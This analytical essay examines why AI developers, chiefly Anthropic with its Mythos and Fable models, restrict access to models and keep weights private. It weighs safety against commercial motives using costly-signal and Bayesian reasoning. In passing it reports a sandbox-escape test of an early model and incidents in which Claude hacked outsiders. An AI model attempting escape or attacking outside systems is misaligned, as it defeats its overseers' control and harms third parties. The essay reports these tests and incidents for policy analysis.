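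The startup AISLE tested smaller models and reported that even some small open ones could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. This would matter to defenders, since many of them could search in parallel with cheap models. But recognising a flaw is much easier once someone has pointed the model to the right code, and AISLE's result does not establish that a small model could have searched an entire operating system and found the flaw by itself.

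The maintainers of curl, a code library that programs use to transfer data, had already scanned their code with several other AI tools. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. This was a hard test, because curl is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, but the result suggests that Mythos added little where defenders had already used other AI tools thoroughly.

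AISI found that Mythos was a more capable attacker than earlier models but could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In another test, which Anthropic reported in the system card, testers asked an early version to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It found no new way out when the testers had configured the sandbox properly and kept it up to date.

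Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had made a video about Mythos that critics called too alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he says he is "50/50" on the question. The evidence supports a firmer answer if one separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Anthropic's alarm about exploits was largely justified. Its case that Mythos was a great advance in finding flaws, rather than a very good model with a very large budget, was much weaker.

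### Altman's charge

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He conceded that some safety concerns are real, so his complaint was partly about how Anthropic was using them.

The commercial explanation has some support. Anthropic said its model could surpass almost every human at hacking, then allowed only about 50 organisations to try it. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained, "you can’t evaluate it yourself", and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The timing of the general release also invited suspicion. Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before launching Fable 5, and a company about to go public benefits from having a famous product that customers can buy.

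But the publicity explanation fits poorly with what Anthropic did. If Anthropic had only wanted to sound impressive, it would have had little reason to publish a system card saying that the risk of catastrophe was low and describing attacks that Mythos failed to carry out. It also gave the model to AISI and other outside testers, who could have contradicted its claims. It kept the less restricted versions of Mythos from the public long after the announcement had stopped being news. The latest, Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

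The free credits are weaker evidence of sincerity than they might seem, because a company could easily justify spending as much on advertising. At full price they are worth $100 million, which is less than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026, and serving the requests probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million.

If Anthropic really had built the best hacking model in the world, saying so would both alert defenders and impress customers. Altman's charge could therefore be true even if the danger was real, as his own concession implies. To show that publicity drove the decision, he would need evidence that Anthropic exaggerated or that it would have released the model if nobody had been watching. The FFmpeg example is slight evidence of exaggeration, but Epoch AI's finding about exploits is much stronger evidence against it.

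OpenAI's own conduct makes it harder to sustain the charge that restricting a hacking model is marketing. By the time Fable 5 came out, OpenAI too was giving only vetted users unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It also had a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 and a programme for defenders called Daybreak.

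OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and kept the less restricted abilities for vetted users. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the one real difference was that it first withheld the whole class of model for nine weeks. Altman could fairly ask why Anthropic had not sold a version with safeguards in April. Anthropic could reply that Mythos was considerably better at building exploits than GPT-5.5 and needed better safeguards, which took time to build and test.

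### Whether Anthropic had enough computers

The best evidence that Anthropic had another reason to withhold Mythos comes from the company. Before the April announcement, it accidentally published a draft blog post about the model. The draft described Mythos as very expensive to serve and said that Anthropic would need to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information. Claude was already becoming less reliable because Anthropic had too few servers to meet demand.

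Lee (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic publicly gave safety as its only motive. That is hard to reconcile with the draft. The cost problem may have become less important by April, but Anthropic had plainly considered it a reason to wait.

White House officials also suspected a shortage. David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, and others believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". But Anthropic was talking about adding several dozen organisations. It could have had enough capacity for 120 organisations and still have had far too little for the hundreds of millions of people it later said could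 use Fable 5.

Later events are also consistent with a shortage of computing capacity. Parekh reports in *AI* that Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Fable 5 came out after that deal. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. The lower price is what one would expect if Anthropic had first made the model more efficient, as the draft said it would, though a company can cut its price without a fall in its costs.

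In the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little computing capacity by any reasonable standard. He said it had planned for demand to grow tenfold in a year, but revenue had more than tripled in a single quarter, a pace of 80-fold growth a year. He thought a company in that position could get the computers it needed, though it "might just take a month or two". Anthropic began selling Fable two months after announcing Mythos.

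A shortage of computers cannot fully explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos, however. During the shortage that followed Fable's launch, Anthropic planned to remove Fable from its monthly subscriptions and charge for each use. It abandoned the plan in July under pressure from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 20 July its more expensive subscriptions included Fable with a cap on use, according to *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic rationed Fable through prices and limits, without asking customers whether an attack on their software could affect 100 million people.

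Anthropic could have rationed Mythos by price in April, charging $25 and $125 from the first day and selling to anyone who would pay. Instead it gave away scarce computing time to organisations chosen for the software they maintained. Capacity is even less likely to explain the restrictions since June, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights and should cost about the same to run. They differ in their safeguards, and Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public while limiting Mythos 5 to vetted users.

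Limited capacity may well have delayed general release from April to June, along with the work on safeguards. The model's danger is a much better explanation than capacity for who got Mythos first and why the public still cannot buy the less restricted version.

### Keeping rivals from copying Mythos

Withholding Mythos also made it harder to copy. Someone with thousands of fake accounts could send millions of requests to an ordinary Claude model, but could not sign up for Project Glasswing. If the White House was right that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers to help build Kimi K3, this protection ended when Fable 5 went on sale.

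But Anthropic chose odd partners for a company worried mainly about copying. Google competes with it directly, and NVIDIA builds models and gives them away. Both had contracts that limited their use of Mythos to cybersecurity, and Anthropic could monitor what they sent, so neither could easily have trained a rival model on Mythos without getting caught. Still, the simplest protection against copying would have been to exclude them.

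Releasing Fable after nine weeks also fits this explanation poorly, since copying can begin as soon as a model goes on sale. Anthropic tried to limit copying with a classifier for distillation, so it clearly cared about the problem by June. In April it said only that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, perhaps to people who were not committed to using them safely. That could refer to copying, but rivals could also develop the abilities independently. Delaying copying was probably more a welcome side effect of withholding Mythos than a reason for it.

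### Who gained from early access

The launch partners benefited first. Palo Alto Networks said Mythos and other frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (attacking a system to discover its weaknesses) in less than three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security services, so early access helped them serve customers as well as protect themselves. A small competitor had no such help from Mythos in April, although it could soon buy GPT-5.5. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners.

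Many people who never used Mythos also benefited from it. Amodei said that it found 271 new flaws in Firefox. When Mozilla, which makes the browser, repairs a flaw, it protects everyone who installs the update, including hospitals outside Project Glasswing. Giving a model to a few maintainers of widely used software can therefore protect far more people than have access to the model.

It does much less for software that only one organisation uses. If the hospital has its own program for booking operations, Apple and Microsoft have no reason to examine it, and the hospital could not use Mythos to do so. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Project Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. The June expansion added some healthcare organisations, but Anthropic chose ones whose code many others relied on. Anthropic estimated that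 hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had Mythos, or at most one in a thousand.

Early access for some can also create work for everybody else. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos was good at turning known flaws into exploits before most people had installed the repairs. An attacker with a similar model could work out from each new update what it fixed, then attack organisations that had not yet installed it. As the partners repaired more flaws, the hospital's small technical team had to install more updates quickly.

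Whether withholding Mythos left outsiders worse off depends mainly on whether attackers had it or anything like it. Unauthorised users did reach Mythos, and GPT-5.5 was on sale within weeks, so waiting carried some risk. But a general release in April without good safeguards would also have given criminals Mythos, the stronger model, when software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found.

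Some excluded organisations could also have made little use of Mythos. By June, Anthropic said that the main difficulty had become checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program may not benefit from a tool that finds 100 more flaws when nobody has time to fix the first ten. Anthropic donated $4 million, which helped with this, but offered $100 million for running the model.

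The order of 12 June temporarily took Mythos 5 away from the partners as well. Dozens of researchers and technology workers complained in an open letter that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". The same complaint applied to Anthropic's decision in April, but with less force, because Anthropic had given some defenders access and the danger it cited was better documented than the one the government cited.

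Anthropic also benefited from withholding Mythos. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the White House had considered removing its products from government. Relations improved after agencies began testing Mythos. Glasswing also introduced some of the world's largest companies to a model they would later have to pay for, and gave them a reason to build their security work around it. Anthropic might have gained these benefits even if it had thought only about safety, but they partly offset the sales it lost by withholding the model.

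In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work, which would help with the awkwardness of a company choosing which defenders got access. In October, Anthropic was still choosing, though it had widened access. It introduced three levels of access to its most capable models and invited security teams to apply for the one that suited their work. By then, a team that Anthropic turned down could download GLM-5.3 instead.

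## How safety motives could be told apart from profit motives

A developer that worries about misuse will probably keep its best model's weights private, and so will one that only wants to make money. Outsiders can therefore infer very little about a company's motives from this choice.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how little. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds between a safety motive and a profit motive. A developer driven by safety would offer hosted-only access with a probability of 0.8, since it might decide that a model was harmless and publish it. A developer driven by profit would do so with a probability of 0.7, since it might give a model away to sell something else. (These numbers are invented.) After seeing the company choose hosting, the outsider should believe in the safety motive with this probability:

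**0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%**

Now suppose the company turns down a large contract because it thinks the customer is dangerous. A safety-driven developer might do this with a probability of 0.6, and a profit-driven one with a probability of 0.1:

**0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) = 86%**

Turning down the contract is less likely than hosting under either motive, but it is much better evidence of motive. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely the act is under one motive than under the other. That ratio is 6 to 1 for turning down the contract and 8 to 7 for hosting.

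Two reasonable people can also see the same act and still disagree about the motive because they started with different beliefs. A sceptic who began by giving the safety motive a 10% chance would go up to 11% after seeing the hosting, or to 40% after seeing the company refuse the contract.

Repeated hosting doesn't help much either. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each as weak as hosting, would raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to 79%. But a company's decisions to keep ten models private aren't independent, because whatever explains the first probably explains the other nine.

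The calculation also treats safety and profit as rival explanations, when most companies have both motives. It is more useful to ask which motive a company acts on when the two conflict. They don't conflict when a company hosts a model that is both dangerous and valuable, so that decision reveals little about which motive is stronger. The answer may also depend on how much money is at stake. A company might give up $10 million to prevent some danger but not $10 billion.

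### Costly signals

Any company can say that it cares about safety. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks for better evidence. It borrows the idea of a costly signal from international relations, where the usual example is a government mobilising its troops. Mobilising is expensive, so other governments take it more seriously than a speech.

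A costly signal works only if a sincere company would accept the cost and an insincere one would not. Suppose a safety measure costs a company $500 million in sales. A company that cares only about profit would not adopt it for $100 million worth of goodwill, but would for $600 million worth. In the second case, outsiders can't infer from the lost sales that the company cares about safety.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four kinds of costly signal, following Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

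- **Tying hands** means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, such as the cost of building a testing facility.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later, such as the cost of letting inspectors check a system year after year.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start, but the company can earn them back depending on what it does afterwards. Research into models that people can understand more easily is an example.

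Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's main example of a company paying such a cost is Anthropic, which had an early version of Claude in 2022 but held it back until OpenAI had released ChatGPT. They count the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost, and they thought the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 was a less successful signal. Toner was praising a competitor, since she was on OpenAI's board at the time.

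Amodei has since said that Anthropic feared starting an arms race. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI".

In hindsight, Anthropic gave up a great deal by delaying the release of its chatbot in 2022. The delay is evidence of a safety motive, because a young company that needed investors had good reason to show off a working chatbot. But the strength of that evidence depends on what Anthropic expected to lose at the time. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even the people who made it, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up only some attention and a modest early business. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than the later value of the consumer market would suggest.

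It may also be weak evidence about Anthropic today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is about how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper describes two problems that also apply to companies.

A company's past restraint may not reveal its motives, because the stakes can grow. Someone with bad intentions can behave well while it means giving up little, then stop once there is far more to gain. Anthropic was a small company when it delayed releasing Claude. By 2026 it had enormous spending commitments, so a similar delay would now be much harder to afford.

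The other problem is that aims can change. A signal may accurately reflect the aims of the people who send it, then become misleading when other people take over or the same people get used to having power. Anthropic, for example, had no public shareholders in 2022. A developer therefore has to keep sending costly signals as it grows, and recent signals should count for more.

### Publishing old models

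Keeping a model's weights private prevents almost no further harm once an equally capable open-weight model exists. A developer that withheld the weights only for safety could then publish them, but one protecting its revenue might not want to, because customers often keep paying for an old closed model when a better open one is available.

OpenAI released a family of open-weight models called gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). These were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. But OpenAI built them to be given away, so their release is little evidence of what it does with a hosted-only product once the safety risk has passed.

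GPT-4 is a better case. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in 2025 and from its API on 23 October 2026, and has kept the weights private. By the summer of 2025, an open-weight Qwen model was beating GPT-4.1, a later and better model, on tests of science and coding. Danger is therefore a poor explanation for keeping GPT-4 private, and so is revenue from GPT-4, since OpenAI no longer sells it. OpenAI might fear that a free GPT-4 would take business from its cheapest current models, but many other free models would do that better.

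Elon Musk's xAI comes closest to routinely publishing its old models. It released Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2 in August 2025, when Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Grok 2's licence forbids using it to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Six months later, in February 2026, xAI had not yet released Grok 3 openly. Asked that month whether it would, Musk answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026).

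Google publishes Gemma, a separate family of lighter models, but keeps Gemini private. It is still often counted among the companies that are opening up, as in an article by Analytics India Magazine. Anthropic has not published any Claude model, old or new.

| Developer | Open-weight language models | Former leading models |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 1, Grok 2 | Has published two, with limits on the use of Grok 2 |
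| OpenAI | GPT-2, gpt-oss | Has kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 private |
| Google | Gemma | Has kept Gemini private |
| Anthropic | None | Has kept every Claude private |

Keeping the weights of old models closed is awkward for Anthropic in particular, because Amodei has called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. Anthropic released the first Claude in March 2023, and it probably has no dangerous ability that today's open-weight models lack.

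There are reasons to hold back an old model that have nothing to do with revenue, however:

- An attacker could use the old model to practise on the new one. If a developer trained both to refuse harmful requests in similar ways, a trick that someone works out with full access to the old weights may also work on the hosted model.
- Models memorise some of their training text, which can include personal information and copyrighted books. A developer can filter this out of a hosted model's answers, but has no such control over a downloaded copy.
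- Two models can be equal on the tests and unequal elsewhere. AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did not cover biology.
- The weights reveal something about how the developer designs its models. If it still uses the same methods, publishing could help others build stronger and more dangerous ones.
- Someone has to prepare the release, test it and answer for it, and those people could be working on the safety of current models.

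The worry about practising attacks seems the most serious to leading developers and their imitators alike, since it applies to any company whose current safeguards resemble its old ones. The worry about biology is reasonable for Opus 4.6 but weak for a model from early 2023. The point about design is both a safety reason and a commercial one, and most of the restrictions on Fable also serve both purposes. xAI's releases suggest that the legal and practical obstacles can be overcome, at least by a company willing to take some risks.

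Suppose reasons like these give a safety-driven developer a 60% chance of keeping its old models private, while a profit-driven one has a 90% chance. Seeing a company keep its old models private would then lower an outsider's belief that it is driven by safety from 50% to 40%. The drop is modest, but hosting a frontier model has the opposite effect and raises that belief.

Publishing an old model would also be weak evidence of good motives. A company gives up little revenue by doing so when few people still pay for the model, and it can still forbid competitors to learn from it, as xAI has done.

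### Choosing the narrowest restriction

If two restrictions would prevent the same harm, a developer concerned only with that harm has no reason to choose the broader one. When a developer does choose it, one can look at what else it restricts and who is worse off as a result.

When Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the market in July 2026, it came with a restriction that was plainly too broad. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* reports that the company warned some routine coding and debugging would temporarily go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Amazon's trick looked so much like ordinary debugging that the new safeguard blocked a great deal of harmless work along with a small danger.

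But profit cannot explain the classifiers' extra breadth, because it hurt Anthropic's own customers and stood to benefit OpenAI. The more likely explanation is that Anthropic was rushing to satisfy the government. The company promised to make the classifiers more precise over the following weeks.

Fable's limit on AI research was also too broad, but in that case the unnecessary part affected Anthropic's competitors. An overly broad restriction may just be poorly designed, but it becomes evidence of a commercial motive when the developer benefits from the excess.

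If the test is whether a less restrictive option would work, hosting does fairly well for the most dangerous models. A customer might prefer to run such a model on its own computers with the safeguards locked in place, but nobody has a dependable way to lock them. For a harmless model, publishing the weights is less restrictive and already works.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a narrower rule was available at the time. In June, someone could reasonably have suspected that Fable's biology filter was broader than any real danger required. Anthropic did not narrow it until September, but the work may have taken that long. The breadth of a new restriction is therefore weak evidence of a profit motive. It becomes stronger evidence if the restriction stays broad long after the developer could have narrowed it.

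### Published criteria and an end date

A company that decides case by case can always find a safety reason for what it wanted to do anyway. It has less room for this if it writes down the rule beforehand. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, sets out the general form: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, then the developer must have certain protections in place. When the developer writes the rule, it does not yet know whether following it will be profitable. (Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.)

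In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold obliged OpenAI to use stronger safeguards. Because an existing rule required them, these safeguards are better evidence of a safety motive than an improvised restriction would have been. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was closer to improvised, because its own policy had not required it.

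A threshold sets when restrictions begin, but a commercial motive is more likely to affect when they end. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) shows that once one developer has demonstrated an ability, others can reproduce it more and more cheaply, so more of them will find it worth acquiring. A restriction on the original model then protects less and less. A developer that cared only about the danger could therefore say in advance what would make the restriction pointless.

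Anthropic has set specific, dated targets for some of its safety work, but none for publishing the weights of a Claude model. In February 2026 it committed to building its own system, by 1 January 2027, for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders to whom Anthropic offers rewards for finding such workarounds. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic finished on 6 October. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but the target was specific enough that it could have visibly missed it.

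Z.ai set the clearest end date so far, for its two-week pause before publishing GLM-5.3. Z.ai is not generally considered the most cautious developer, so an end date is evidence that a developer is candid about a restriction, not that it made the right decision.

A promise to publish a model would be better tied to a condition than to a date. For example, a developer could promise to publish its model six months after an independent tester finds an open-weight model that matches its own in hacking, biology and chemistry, unless the tester identifies some other danger. This would avoid the pressure to release a dangerous model just because a set date had arrived.

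A company can change any such promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. The third version, in 2026, dropped this commitment. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, said Anthropic was abandoning a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. That may be too harsh, since a company can sincerely make a promise and later find it unworkable. But a published rule is evidence of a company's motives only to the extent that abandoning it would embarrass the company, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it abandoned this one.

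### Checks by outsiders

Outsiders would need to guess less if they could see what the developer sees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei says it has begun working with such evaluators.

Evaluators could run tests to settle some important disputes, such as whether a model is as dangerous as its developer says or whether a distillation classifier blocks harmless research. But these tests would not show why a company kept its weights private. To find that out, an evaluator would have to read the company's emails and revenue forecasts. Anthropic's accidentally published draft about Mythos is the kind of document that would help.

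Evaluators also need to be independent. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let AI companies pay the evaluators who inspect them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and that system works tolerably well, but the law requires those audits and investors can sue an auditor who overlooks a fraud.

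Voluntary access may also shrink when it matters most. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects that voluntary agreements to share information with the US government will probably become inadequate as companies have more to lose from transparency. A developer with little to hide risks little by admitting inspectors, so its decision to admit them reveals more about its motives when they are about to find something that would cost it money.

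### Calvin's nine criticisms

In October 2026, a critic and the head of Anthropic argued publicly about almost exactly this subject. The dispute began with a leaked draft law that would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law would have overridden some state laws.

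Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill angered many people who work on AI safety. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that it read like business interests defeating safety concerns. Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put ideas Anthropic had already published into legal language and left out some that the company also wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

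Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, was not satisfied. On 19 October he wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He thought the draft was part of a pattern, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, gives his nine examples:

1. Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips.
2. It made deals for $500 billion of computing capacity.
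3. Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends enormous amounts of computing on speeding up its own AI research.
5. It dropped the commitment to slow down or stop by itself.
6. It wrote a second, weaker set of safety rules, with nothing binding about models used inside the company.
7. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not of bad goals. It later walked this back.
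8. It commented, after the White House reached an accord with AI companies on superintelligence, that "you can't do safety from second place".
9. It showed Congress the draft law.

Amodei answered that the chips, the computing deals and the research spending were ordinary business that began before he called for the industry to slow down. He defended both changes to the safety rules as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft law better.

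He has a point about ordinary business. His strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to stay at the frontier and show other companies that responsible development is possible. Companies would buy chips whether they were following that strategy or only wanted to win, so the purchases, like hosting, do little to distinguish the two motives. The theory is a little convenient, though, because almost nothing Anthropic does to compete can count as evidence against it.

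The dropped commitment is the strongest evidence on Calvin's list. It mattered only when safety and business conflicted, and Anthropic removed it before having to sacrifice any business to honor it. The draft law is strong evidence too, but it has a more innocent explanation than Calvin allows. Anthropic had lost its best model for 19 days in June because of an order it considered unjustified. It could sincerely believe that the government should have to meet a higher standard and also have a great deal of money at stake.

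### Amodei's nine decisions

In his reply on 21 October, Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer and hurt Anthropic commercially. He thought they far outweighed Calvin's nine. The table adds what Anthropic may have gained from each.

| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, and other state laws | Political enemies | Rivals have to meet standards that Anthropic was ready for |
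| Strict safeguards on biology | Lost and irritated customers | Lower risk of a disaster involving Claude |
| Delaying the Mythos class of models | Months of sales and part of its lead | Publicity, better relations with the government, and time to cut running costs |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on regulation | Very little | Influence over the rules |
| Its dispute with the Department of Defense | Government business, and contractors who moved to other suppliers | Respect from some employees and customers |
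| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Angry suppliers | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies | Several hundred million dollars of revenue | Fewer chances for rivals to copy Claude |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Staff time, and material for critics | Trust |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | A large share of the owners' wealth | Goodwill around the sale of shares |

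The biology safeguards are the best evidence on the list. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Amodei said biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. Amodei also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. A company interested only in profit would also want to avoid a catastrophe, but it would probably have accepted a looser filter, especially while customers were complaining.

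Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense was expensive. CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that several defence contractors had begun moving to other AI companies before a court could rule on the government's demands. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a large loss on principle. But the principle concerned military uses of AI, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about why the company keeps its weights private.

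Delaying Mythos is harder to assess, because part of the delay would have happened anyway. Amodei said that Anthropic had such models in February, did not sell them generally until June, and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". About fifteen weeks passed between wide use inside the company and the launch of Fable 5. Any developer would have spent some of those weeks on testing, so Anthropic sacrificed less than the full fifteen weeks. Anthropic was also trying to make the model cheaper to run, and *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes an observer who thought that "unit economics" was also blocking the release.

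Anthropic needed some courage to support SB 53 and export controls, because SB 53 annoyed the federal government and export controls annoyed the companies that sell Anthropic its chips. Both policies also put competitors at a disadvantage. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Amodei's account of the state laws as a way to show investors that Anthropic has a head start in complying with them. Amodei replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. His reply only partly answers the commentary, because a stronger law could have given a well-prepared company a bigger head start.

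The gift of stock may well be the most expensive item, but it is evidence about how much wealth the owners want to keep. They could give away 5% of the company and still run it to maximize profit, which would make the gift worth more.

### Whether the reply about ulterior motives succeeds

Amodei anticipated that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his nine decisions. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that the decisions came at substantial cost and doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he adds that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

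The reply works against a critic who merely points out that a decision benefits the company. Nearly every decision a large company makes will benefit it somehow, so a benefit alone doesn't prove a profit motive. If any possible benefit were enough to discredit a decision, no act could count as evidence of a safety motive, and the critic's view would no longer depend on what Anthropic did.

It works less well against someone who compares the costs with the commercial gains. For the biology safeguards, the cost is well documented and the commercial gain is small. For export controls, the benefit of slowing down Chinese competitors could easily outweigh the harm from irritating a supplier that still wants to sell chips. For Mythos, one of the other motives appears in Anthropic's own draft.

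The nine decisions may also share a single ulterior motive, the desire for a reputation as the responsible AI company. Suppose each decision were one and a half times as likely under a safety motive as under a profit motive. If the nine were independent, they would take an outsider from even odds to about 97% confidence in a safety motive. But if a desire for that reputation could explain all nine, they should count for little more than one decision, which would take the outsider only to 60%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since wanting that reputation would explain a published essay much better than it would explain a fight with the Pentagon.

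Amodei's own theory strengthens this objection. In his November essay, he says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then adopt the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers. This "race to the top" relies on what he calls "market-like forces", so it works only to the extent that responsible behaviour is profitable, whereas his answer to Calvin depends on it being expensive.

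A practice may both lose a company sales this year and help it attract good engineers for the next five. But the better the race to the top works at making responsible behavior profitable, the less anyone can learn about Anthropic's motives from that behavior.

Neither list mentions the weights of old models. Three of Amodei's decisions concern who can use Claude and for what, but Anthropic could make all three and still keep the weights of every Claude model private forever. Publishing the weights of the March 2023 Claude, or naming the conditions under which Anthropic would publish them, would have more directly addressed the suspicion that Anthropic hosts its models to make money, and would have cost less than almost anything on his list.

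## How open-weight advocates read the coincidence

Many people who want AI companies to publish their weights think profit is enough to explain hosting, since hosting would make money even if it made nobody safer. They also argue that, whatever anyone's motives, hosting gives a few companies too much power and the safety rules these companies ask for would keep out their competitors.

### A business model or a safety policy

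Delangue can be right that hosting is a business model and not a safety policy even if nobody is lying. A safety policy should depend on the danger, so a company with one would guard a model that can help design a virus more closely than one that can only summarise meetings. But Anthropic has kept the weights of even the first Claude private, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4 while telling the government that its models were not especially risky. If a company offers even its harmless models only through hosting, danger can't be its only reason.

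This is a good argument about APIs, but Delangue applied the same slogan to limited releases, where it is much weaker. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview most tightly, Fable 5 less and its weaker models least, so the limits varied with the danger. It is fair to call Anthropic's hosting a business model, but its rules about who may use which model look much more like a safety policy.

Delangue's condition is that a company be open about its business reasons. OpenAI met this condition with GPT-3, but Anthropic did not quite meet it with Mythos, because it left out the running costs that its draft had mentioned.

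### Concentrated power

If a few companies host the best models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Delangue has said that this creates an "asymmetry of power" and that open models can reduce it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter from Nvidia that other companies also signed, argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

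On 12 June the Commerce Department sent an order to one company, and every Fable 5 customer lost the model for 19 days. The department could not have cut off a model that thousands of companies had already downloaded. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Anthropic objected to the order with much the same argument that signatories of the open-weights letter later made. The comparison is fair up to a point, because both complained about restrictions that went further than the evidence of danger. But Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, which is only possible before a developer publishes the weights.

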